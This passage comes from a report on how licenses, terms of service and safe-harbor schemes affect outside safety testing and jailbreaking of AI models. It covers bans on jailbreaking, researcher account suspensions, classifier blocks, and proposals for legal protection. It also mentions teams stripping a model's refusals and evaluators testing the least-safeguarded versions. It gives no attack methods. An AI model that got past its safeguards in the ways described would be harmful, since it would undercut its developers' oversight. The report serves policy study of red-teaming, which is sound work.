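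The clause does not affect text-only models. In the Hugging Face thread *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, a user called ptrdvn asked whether the same clause in the Llama 3.3 policy covered the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta's Llama team answered that this model was text only.

According to Meta's FAQ, someone who lives in the EU but works for a company based elsewhere may use the multimodal models for that job but not for personal projects. An American testing company could therefore have its Berlin office examine Llama 4, while a company based in Berlin could not. The FAQ also bars the European affiliate of a non-EU company from helping to develop or distribute anything with the models.

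The FAQ does not address universities. A public university is not obviously a "company", so the exclusion may not cover it, and its staff could then argue by analogy that they may use the models at work. But each researcher is also an individual domiciled in the EU, and the exception for employees mentions only companies based outside the EU. Researchers on a joint project between a university in California and one in Munich would be wise to ask Meta before splitting the fine-tuning between them.

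European researchers can still test products that include the multimodal models from the outside, because the exclusion doesn't apply to end users of those products. They can't retrain the models or examine their weights this way, so in practice their access is closer to what a hosted model allows, even though the rest of the world can download the models.

### Terms that change after the download

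A long study needs stable terms, but Google reserves the right to update the Gemma policy "from time to time", without limiting the reasons. Its terms for the older Gemma models incorporate the policy by web address, so on a plain reading, a team that downloads one of these models today also agrees to whatever uses the policy forbids in future. Google may end the license for any breach, after which the user must delete the model and every derivative. Google also claims the right to restrict suspected violations "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do this on a university computer with no internet connection.

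Meta's terms are less clear about which version of its policy applies. The Llama 4 license requires users to follow a policy at a given web address, and the policy directs readers there for the "most recent copy". The policy does not state whether a new version binds someone who downloaded the model under an old one. Researchers can easily save dated copies of both documents, which would at least show what they agreed to at the time.

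NVIDIA's update clause was narrower than Google's because it covered only changes needed to comply with laws and regulations. But if a government had required safeguards on open-weight models, NVIDIA could have added a matching license condition for existing users. NVIDIA can no longer do this under its 2026 agreement, and Google can't do it for Gemma 4, which uses the Apache 2.0 license.

### Strict and lenient readings

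Most of these clauses do not restrict safety research if they are read according to their purpose. Their drafters were worried about people who want to use a model for malware or fraud, whereas a researcher wants to know whether the model would help them. The Llama 4 policy ends with addresses for reporting risky content and security problems, and someone has to get the model to produce risky content before reporting it. Courts also tend to interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them.

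The wording favors the strict reading, though. Google's Gemma policy exempts scientific purposes only from its ban on sexually explicit content, so Google probably chose not to exempt them from the other bans. When NVIDIA softened its guardrail clause in October 2025, it allowed replacement guardrails but added no exception for research. Meta's FAQ invites researchers and academic institutions whose use is "currently prohibited" to send a detailed request, which Meta will consider case by case. Meta would have little reason to offer this if it thought research was already exempt.

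The lenient reading seems reasonable in most cases for tests that only involve prompts, with malicious code as the most likely exception. It is much harder to defend for a team that deliberately trains away a model's refusals and uploads the result. A cautious university would be right to hesitate under the terms for Llama 4 and the older Gemma models, and under NVIDIA's April 2025 text. More than half of the most popular models are under Apache 2.0 or MIT, so a team can avoid the question by choosing one of those, unless it wants to study Llama 4 in particular.

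Searches on NVIDIA's guardrail clause found no case of a developer enforcing such a clause against a researcher. The searches were not aimed specifically at such disputes, and a private warning from a company's lawyers would leave no public record. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring to a researcher who has already decided to go ahead, but it may not persuade an employer who has to approve the project with the clause in view.

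The risk is also greater for researchers who publish their work. According to Meta's FAQ, the company cannot see what people do with a downloaded Llama model unless they send it their inputs and outputs or publish them. Someone who removes the safeguards for private use is therefore unlikely to hear from Meta, while a researcher who publishes an account of the same procedure has publicly documented a possible breach. Asking Meta first would avoid this, but the FAQ sets no deadline for an answer and no criteria for approval. Independent testers would also have to show the developer their plans and wait for permission.

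## Do the terms of hosted models deter outside testers?

The terms probably deter some outside testers, but nobody has measured how many. Most major providers forbid jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards) and can close a tester's account if they notice an attempt. Researchers tend to use the same accounts for their other work, so one red-teaming experiment could interrupt several unrelated projects.

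### Seven developers' policies in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each company's main model, it checked whether outsiders could see more than the final output, and whether the company had a program for researchers or offered testers any legal protection. It also checked whether the company explained how it enforced its usage policy, gave users a reason when it blocked them, and let them appeal.

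All seven companies had a usage policy. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms for popular systems banned much of the work, including jailbreaks, that had exposed those systems' weaknesses. The terms also let companies take legal action over a breach.

Users could find out little about how the companies applied these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic described their enforcement in some detail. Google and Inflection gave users some reason for a block, and OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney accepted appeals. No company did all three. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* reports similar figures from a 2023 transparency index. Three of the ten leading developers in that index disclosed how they enforced their policies, and two gave users any justification. The two counts share several companies and researchers, so they don't corroborate each other much.

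Cohere's usage policy was more permissive. It allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks", provided that testers reported harmful outputs immediately and used them only to document the attack.

Researcher access programs offered another way to test the models, but few people could use them. OpenAI had a program, and Anthropic had a limited one for early access. Longpre and colleagues criticize such programs for often not telling applicants they had been rejected. They also report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Applicants who hear nothing must either keep waiting or test the model anyway and risk losing their account.

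### Suspensions and fear of reprisal

Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. As a result, nobody else can check how many cases there were or what the researchers had done.

The paper does describe the case of one of its 23 authors, Reid Southen, an artist who helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

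Midjourney also added to its terms that if a user knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues see this threat as an attempt to deter copyright research. The wording covers any user who infringes, but someone checking whether the model copies film stills has an obvious reason to worry.

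The evidence of deterrence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who waited to see what happened to the first people to try something. Others chose milder attacks or worked with text instead of more provocative images, and some shared their findings only with close contacts.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who had decided against doing safety research, including people deterred by the legal risk. That would make deterrence look smaller than it is. But they were also arguing for a safe harbor, a promise to protect good-faith researchers, and people who have had trouble with a provider are more likely to join such an effort, which would have the opposite effect. It is hard to tell which bias is larger.

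Plenty of researchers went ahead with testing despite the bans. The same paper cites about twenty published studies of jailbreaks, other attacks and automated red teaming, some of which share authors with it. It also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The terms may still have changed which experiments people chose, but a list of published papers can't show that.

### What changed by the end of 2025

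After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection in January 2024 from security research to "academic research related to model safety", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope of the protection ambiguous.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Six of the original authors wrote this brief, and it relies on the same review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about what the companies had done in the meantime.

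Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) examined newer documents in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*. They collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found no changes when they submitted the paper in January 2026. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the longest, then checked the other four companies' terms against this list and added any clauses that Anthropic didn't have. They grouped all the clauses into 15 categories.

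These are the categories that matter most to testers, with each provider's total at the bottom:

| Forbidden or restricted use | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing the platform, often including breaching guardrails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compromising computers or networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Developing weapons | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Spreading misinformation | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
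| Creating harmful content, such as bullying or self-harm material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Creating sexually explicit content | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Surveillance, censorship and criminal justice | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Categories covered, out of 15 | 15 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

The totals may overstate how strict Anthropic and OpenAI are, because Davidson and colleagues took the categories from those two companies' terms. An empty cell also doesn't mean that a provider permits the activity, since all five ban illegal activities, which would cover a good deal of hacking and weapons work. The table has no entry for DeepSeek under fraud, although Davidson and colleagues write in the text that all five providers have some language about it.

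The first row matters most for red-teamers. Davidson and colleagues conclude that research on breaching guardrails would be prohibited "red-teaming or not", despite its importance. This is one of four categories, out of 15, that appear in all five sets of terms, so a tester can't avoid the problem by choosing a provider with shorter terms.

### Security research and vague terms

OpenAI's terms forbid using its services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting that review, and point out that this could rule out OpenAI's models for projects funded by the military or security services. OpenAI also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based only on their traits or a profile, which could block research into online warning signs of terrorism.

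These examples mostly concern people who want to use a model to study something else, but the national security clause could also affect people testing the model itself. If a government agency pays a university to find out whether ChatGPT would help someone plan an attack, the purpose is arguably national security, so the team may need OpenAI's approval before testing the company's product.

Other clauses are hard to apply because their limits are unclear. Anthropic forbids developing a product, or supporting an existing service, that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior by impairing their decisions. Davidson and colleagues worry about psychology experiments, which often deceive participants temporarily. A laboratory experiment is not obviously a product or a service, so a researcher could argue that the clause doesn't apply. A university ethics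 board might still want Anthropic to confirm this.

The first difficulty with Google is finding the right document, because the rules are split among terms for the Gemini API, more general terms for Google's APIs, and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Davidson and colleagues found these documents broad and vague.

A company's own conduct is an unreliable guide to what its terms mean. OpenAI's service terms state that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition, but in January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health.

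Davidson and colleagues did not interview any affected researchers, and they say that interviews would help validate their conclusions. Their paper is good evidence that a careful reader can't always tell what the terms allow, but it doesn't show whether researchers read the terms this carefully or change their plans afterwards.

They also complain about the work of following several sets of terms that change at irregular intervals. Open Terms Archive makes this a little easier. Since November 11, 2025, it has tracked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services, checking them twice a day. But all five sets of terms prohibit jailbreaking, and for red-teamers the strictness of that clause is a bigger obstacle than the number of documents.

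### Does Google allow jailbreaking?

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on November 6, 2025. Two people read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about them, then settled their differences with a colleague experienced in legal terms. The team found that all the terms except Google's expressly prohibited jailbreaking and reverse engineering (working out how a system is built by taking it apart or probing it).

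Google's exception is doubtful. The annotation table in the online version of the study, AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use*, has "no" with an asterisk for whether each of the six services allows reverse engineering. Stanford HAI had listed Gemini, along with ChatGPT and Claude, among the systems that company policies don't let researchers jailbreak. Davidson and colleagues also included Google among the providers that prohibit platform abuse.

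The researchers may have examined different documents. Pandit and colleagues counted a linked document only if the terms made it part of the contract, while Davidson and colleagues included Google's separate policy on prohibited uses. Even if Google's main terms have no express ban, a tester would be unwise to treat that as permission.

The study also found several terms that could make testing riskier. All six providers make users solely responsible for outputs as well as inputs, so a red-teamer who gets a model to produce something harmful is responsible for the result under the contract. None explains which violations lead to a suspension and which end the contract. Anthropic can also degrade the service but doesn't say what that involves. A tester who didn't know their service had been degraded might report that the model was weaker than it is.

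Mistral's terms prohibit the "customer" from reporting any "serious incident" to an authority unless AI laws require it. Pandit and colleagues note that the terms don't distinguish between businesses and individual consumers. Read literally, the clause could stop an outside tester from reporting a dangerous failure to a regulator. Enforcing it against an academic would be strange, but the wording could still worry a university's lawyers.

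The terms show some signs of improvement since 2024. Pandit and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered human intervention in decisions to suspend or terminate an account, whereas Longpre and colleagues had found no appeals process at Anthropic or Google. However, the two studies looked at different documents. Pandit and colleagues also read the terms as a consumer in the European Union would, so researchers elsewhere may not have the same option.

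### Mistaken blocks and bans in 2026

The most recent reports of suspensions involve people who were using AI to study other products. On October 23, 2026, a security researcher who posts as log4j announced that OpenAI had closed his account for "cyber abuse", according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. The account held about $500 of credit. He said he had only been reverse engineering his own Samsung television and had never used OpenAI's models to build an attack.

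OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologized and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" it. An OpenAI researcher had already said publicly that most of these blocks were accidental, because the boundary is hard to draw, and that reverse engineering had never been banned on Codex, the company's coding agent.

The case was one of several. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported on a wider crackdown in November. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of Codex bans to October 12 and notes that all reports of closed accounts concerned OpenAI. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained of refusals.

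*Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that neither company officially bans this kind of work. The blocks come from classifiers, automated systems that scan requests for signs of danger. The researcher with the television lost his account without breaking any rule against reverse engineering, so rewriting OpenAI's terms would not have protected him.

The classifiers can also interfere with a test without closing anyone's account. When one flags a request to Anthropic's Fable or Opus 5.5 models as cyber-related, Claude Code runs it again on an older model, Opus 4.8. Cornelißen reports that the session then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. Anyone using Claude Code to test how Fable handles hacking requests would have to watch for this, or they could record Opus 4.8's answers as Fable's.

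Even fairly innocent questions can trigger a block. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April 2026 to find interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code, and being refused. Anthropic had just introduced a verification program for cybersecurity users. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the only official option for legitimate researchers who ran into such blocks was to submit Anthropic's exemption form.

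None of these people were testing the AI models, so their cases are only indirect evidence about safety research. But if a provider's systems can wrongly flag someone studying a television as an attacker, they could easily do the same to a red-teamer who is actually trying to get a model to write malware.

Providers also cut people off on purpose. VentureBeat reported that xAI staff lost access to Claude through the coding tool Cursor, and that Cursor attributed this to a new Anthropic policy for all its major competitors. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product and from reverse engineering them. The dispute was about competition, but safety researchers at rival labs may also lose access because of who employs them, whatever they plan to test.

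### Why providers find it hard to make exceptions

A tester and a criminal can send a model the same request for working malware. The provider can see the request, the account details and perhaps some earlier conversations, but not why the person wants the malware. If it exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher from its terms, criminals would make the same claim.

A researcher's affiliation doesn't settle the question either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* shows that a provider may see a researcher as the threat. Especially in biology, a model's answer could be dangerous even if the person asking means well, because someone else might get hold of it.

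Some providers are also legally required to act against misuse. Klyman notes that rules China adopted in July 2023 require providers to respond to illegal uses of generative AI with measures that include warnings, limits on functions and suspension, so a Chinese provider could not simply promise to exempt all testers from enforcement.

Longpre and colleagues accept that separating legitimate research from abuse is difficult without placing a notable burden on the developer. They think the problem is manageable if someone reviews projects in advance or suspensions afterwards. They also concede that others may disagree about the risk of misuse and that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

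Testers are hard to tell from abusers, so providers have good reason to block suspicious requests, even if they are occasionally wrong. That difficulty does much less to justify refusing to hear an appeal. Providers have a better excuse for being vague about why they blocked someone, because details could help an abuser rephrase the request.

Leigh Dodds worries that behavioral-use licenses may deter well-meaning people while bad actors ignore them, and the same concern applies to terms of service. Klyman sees some benefit in this deterrent effect, since a clear policy can limit undesirable uses even when nobody enforces it. Longpre and colleagues warn that it also keeps researchers away from weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting.

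### Has the research stopped or moved?

Some researchers seem to have moved to models that no provider can take away. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that most red teaming focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which was popular partly because people could test it on their own computers without losing an account. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (July 2026) reported that some cybersecurity researchers were leaving heavily restricted American models for open ones, some Chinese. VPNLab.io reports the same move among people who check what data their devices send to manufacturers.

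Someone who uses a hosted model to study a television may lose only some convenience by switching to an open-weight model, but a red-teamer who switches is studying a different model. A jailbreak that works on Llama may not work on ChatGPT, and the only way to find out is to try it there. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they preferred to test systems with millions of users, because flaws in those systems could do harm immediately. So when the terms push red-teamers toward open models, the number of published studies might stay the same while the most widely used products get less scrutiny.

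Not all of this movement is due to the terms. Rigorous testing often requires access to a model's internal workings, a version without safety training for comparison, and a copy that doesn't change during the study. Hosted models rarely provide these. An outsider may not even be able to tell whether a refusal came from the hosted model or from a filter in front of it. A researcher might choose Llama for these reasons even if OpenAI allowed every kind of jailbreak, so the popularity of open models doesn't measure how many people the terms have deterred.

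## What protection and access do good-faith researchers have?

People who test a hosted model without the developer's agreement have little protection. Several developers promise not to sue people who find security holes in their systems, but these promises mostly exclude jailbreaks and do little to stop the developer from closing a tester's account. Researchers who reach an agreement with a developer can get better terms, and sometimes access to a version of the model that is unavailable to the public, but the developer usually chooses which researchers get these agreements.

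### The two promises proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues wrote sample wording for two promises any developer could adopt. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue researchers, and the technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Both are based on promises software companies already make to security researchers.

The legal promise deals mainly with two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorization, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows a suit against someone who breaks a technical lock on a copyrighted work. A developer that adopted the sample wording would treat good-faith testing as authorized under the computer fraud law and give up any claim under section 1201. It would also waive its terms of service as far as the research required and, if somebody else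 sued the researcher, make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

Researchers have some reason to want legal protection. Companies have used the computer fraud law against security researchers, and OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking after the newspaper tested ChatGPT for its copyright lawsuit. But OpenAI made that accusation while defending itself in court, so it is weak evidence of how the company would treat an academic.

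The technical promise probably matters more day to day. A promise not to sue would not have stopped Midjourney from repeatedly closing Reid Southen's account. Under the sample wording, a developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers and could not limit their work because it was bad for the company. It would also have to hear appeals and restore accounts it had restricted by mistake.

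Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to protect good-faith researchers' access. A developer could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give each organization its own access keys, so that the developer could trace any misuse to the organization responsible. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, researchers could start without approval and appeal to independent reviewers if they lost an account.

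Advance approval gives researchers more certainty, but a developer might choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. Appeals are open to more people, but researchers lose access while they wait for an answer. For a doctoral student with a conference deadline, a month's suspension might be almost as damaging as a permanent one.

### Who decides what counts as good faith?

The proposal by Longpre and colleagues starts from the US Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith security research. Under that definition, the researcher must test solely to find or fix a flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The proposal extends the definition to any behavior that a developer's usage policy forbids, so it would cover getting a chatbot to produce hate speech as well as breaking into a server.

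Researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop testing, report it and delete all copies.

Researchers would be protected only if they had followed these rules, regardless of who employed them. The developer could not be the only judge of their conduct, and a court could review it afterwards. In their existing policies, Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, which would let either company withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

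Longpre and colleagues argue that this would not help criminals, because they would fail the conditions. The argument is convincing for lawsuits, since the threat of one was never likely to deter someone writing malware from an anonymous account, but less convincing for suspensions. If a provider leaves an account open while it works out whether the user is a researcher, the user can keep collecting dangerous answers. For research on biological weapons, approval in advance looks safer.

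A company can also waive only its own claims, so it cannot promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Some images are illegal to generate in some countries, even for a test. The Justice Department's 2022 policy advises against charging good-faith security researchers under the computer fraud law. However, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the security company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, it may not cover someone measuring whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, because they are not looking for a security flaw.

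The sample wording suits hosted models better than open-weight ones because it waives terms of use and usage policies but does not mention model licenses. NVIDIA's 2025 guardrail clause was in the license itself, so a university could not have safely relied on the waiver unless NVIDIA had added the license to it.

### From an open letter to state policy

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the authors' announcement of the proposal in March 2024, along with an open letter asking AI companies to adopt it. According to Stanford HAI, over 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter. The idea therefore had wide support among people who knew the field, although the letter doesn't measure how much research the missing protections had prevented.

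In July 2023, many prominent developers had already made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a general one to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. More than a year later, Stanford HAI called the results uneven, though OpenAI had by then widened its legal protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case for a safe harbor to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024). They said Congress encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

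The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, supported legal protection for outside AI testers, comparable to the protection that security researchers have. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing an AI safety bill, and they produced the report. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang worked on both this report and the safe harbor paper, so the endorsement was not entirely independent.

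California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed that September, did much less for outside testers. It protects certain employees who report serious risks and requires large developers to disclose to what extent they involved third-party evaluators, but it does not give those evaluators a safe harbor.

### HackerOne's standard text

HackerOne runs programs in which organizations invite outsiders to report security flaws, often for a reward. It launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). An organization that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and to refrain from legal action. The organization also grants researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports them if a third party brings a claim over authorized research. The research covered includes testing for safety bypasses and unintended outputs,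 so jailbreaking can qualify.

This covers most of the legal promise from 2024, but the announcement does not mention keeping accounts open, restoring them or hearing appeals. An exemption from the terms of service should make a suspension harder to justify, but an automated system could still suspend the account before anyone checked for an exemption.

HackerOne's guidance on good faith is close to the 2024 proposal. Under it, an organization should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, or remove protection retroactively. If the two disagree, they should try to reach an agreement, and if they can't, look to best practices and standards. This works reasonably well for ordinary security research, which has had years to develop such practices and standards. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers had very different ideas about when to notify a company and whether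 to publish the prompts they used, so best practices may not settle a dispute about a jailbreak.

The safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer service chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. The bank can promise not to sue a tester who gets the chatbot to reveal account details, but it can't make that promise for OpenAI. If OpenAI's systems flagged the test as an attack, the bank might lose access to the model.

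A similar problem arises when researchers download a model and test it on their own computers. Meta owns whatever rights exist in Llama 4 but does not control a university's copy, so it is unclear whether the framework would cover the test. Meta would do better to add a research exception to the Llama license.

### Have AI developers adopted it?

Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report names any organization that had adopted the AI safe harbor. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but an organization can use HackerOne for ordinary bug reports without adopting the safe harbor.

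The AI safe harbor field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bug bounty policy, dated May 7, 2026. The policy's text also suggests that Anthropic had not adopted the safe harbor framework. It puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope, and Anthropic promises not to sue only if it decides, "in our sole determination", that the researcher acted in good faith. The field may be blank only because nobody filled it in, and Anthropic may have changed its policy since.

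Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but it makes no separate legal promise to those who do, and they will usually have broken its terms to find the jailbreak. Researchers who report a security flaw under the bounty policy must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone else about it. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish.

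A program can carry a HackerOne badge without adopting the terms HackerOne recommends. Anthropic closed an earlier disclosure program in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to the program's record, it had HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers traditional security research. But its policy gave Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith and excluded red teaming of the company's models.

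Other developers make similar distinctions. OpenAI's bounty program for safety problems excludes jailbreaks. Researchers can apply to join the private campaigns it sometimes runs on particular dangers, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. xAI runs its security bounty on HackerOne and asks people to send jailbreaks to its safety team instead. Researchers can usually report a jailbreak somewhere, but a reporting channel does not by itself give them permission to look for one.

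The AI version of the Gold Standard Safe Harbor may spread slowly, judging by the history of the original. HackerOne introduced the original in 2022, describes it as widely adopted, and now turns it on by default for new programs, whereas organizations must opt in to the AI version. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published by the makers of an automated hacking tool, found the original in only 171 (29%) of the 590 programs visible to a researcher's account.

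Adopting either text leaves the rest of a program's rules in place, so a company could adopt the AI safe harbor and still leave its main model out of scope. Rules on automation could be another obstacle, since many red-teamers use software to try thousands of prompts. pwnkit found that 131 programs banned automated tools and only two explicitly allowed them. Those figures come from a search for key phrases and mostly concern website testing, but AI researchers would have to check the same rules.

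Organizations have some reason to be careful about inviting more reports. pwnkit notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided to end their bounty program after they were overwhelmed by AI-generated reports, some of which described flaws in functions that did not exist. But a developer can promise not to sue good-faith researchers without agreeing to pay for every report, so curl's experience is a better argument for limiting rewards than for withholding legal protection.

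### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers have also tried to reduce the legal risk directly by seeking exemptions from section 1201, which the US Copyright Office considers every three years. Security researchers had already won an exemption when, in 2023, a petitioner requested another so that researchers could investigate bias in generative AI. Supporters later described the subject more broadly as AI "trustworthiness".

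The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee supported the request, urging the Copyright Office to extend the security exemption to AI safety, according to HackerOne's guidance. But the Office denied the request in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the recommendation behind the decision, treated generative AI research as a separate class. The head of the Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved them. Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

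That reasoning seems right for most jailbreaks. A tester who persuades a chatbot to answer a forbidden question is using an account the company provided, and it is far from clear that a refusal controls access to a copyrighted work. An exemption would not have changed the company's terms of service or restored a closed account, but it could have reassured a cautious university lawyer, particularly if a test involved getting past an access control to reach the underlying software.

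In the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed on October 28, 2026, to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. It also grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Repair is the only subject mentioned in the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, so it is unclear from that document whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027, so a new one would probably not help anyone before then.

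### What the EU Code asks of developers

The closest that major developers have come to accepting the 2024 proposal is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

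Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to doing their own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without one if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

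After a model's release, the Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its written reasoning if available. The Code does not define an adequate number, but signatories must publish their criteria for judging applications. They must also provide access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This would let evaluators measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, which is very hard to learn through an ordinary account.

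A signatory also may not retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must follow conditions much like those in the 2024 proposal, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. The signatory can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. It needs the evaluators' permission to train its models on their tests.

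These terms are good for an evaluator whom the developer has accepted. On the most natural reading, they do not protect a student who tests the public version of a chatbot without applying to anyone. They also apply only to companies that sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Promise not to sue | Protection for accounts | Who judges good faith | Who can benefit |
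|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Yes | Yes, with appeals | Not the developer alone | Anyone who follows the disclosure rules |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Yes | No explicit promise | Both sides, with best practice as a guide | People testing an adopter's in-scope systems |
| Anthropic's bounty policy, May 2026 | Yes | No explicit promise | Anthropic | People testing its infrastructure and code |
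| EU Code | Yes | Yes | The Code lists conditions | Independent evaluators with access under the Code |

### Access by individual agreement

Government institutes have some of the best access. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CyberScoop reports that both companies said they had given models to government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to attack the models. This is fairly good evidence that these agreements can produce useful findings, though it comes from companies that benefit from appearing cooperative.

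OpenAI also commissions work from its own network of outside red-teamers. It selects members from applicants and decides whom to call on for each project, so some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. The network lets OpenAI find an expert quickly, in chemistry for example, but members have much less freedom to investigate problems OpenAI has not asked about.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would make outside access deeper and more regular. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checks of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

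Such an auditor could answer questions that no change to a license would help with. Someone who only has a model's weights can't find out whether its developer ignored a warning from its own staff, and someone who only has a chatbot account can find out even less. The proposal relies on confidentiality to address this lack of access, because developers are unlikely to show an auditor their internal security measures if the auditor can publish everything.

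### Do private contracts replace public licenses?

An evaluator who works with five developers may have five agreements, each with its own rules on what to test, how to store the results and when to publish. Five agreements are few enough to read, and the evaluator can negotiate their terms, which almost nobody can do with the license on a downloaded model. But each negotiation takes time and usually a lawyer, so an organization with a legal department has a large advantage over a three-person research group.

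Private terms are also harder for outsiders to judge. Anyone can read what the Llama 4 license forbids, but if an evaluator publishes a favorable report under a confidential contract, readers may not know whether the developer chose the tests or could have blocked a bad result. NVIDIA's evaluation license shows how strict such terms can be. It bans disclosing results without consent, and outsiders can read it only because NVIDIA published it as a standard text.

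A common template could reduce the differences between contracts, and HackerOne makes the same argument for standard safe harbors. But a template would not make evaluators independent. Longpre and colleagues point to well-known conflicts of interest when a company selects its own auditors. An evaluator who hopes for access to the company's next model also has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Publishing the terms on testing, payment and publication would at least let readers take these conflicts into account.

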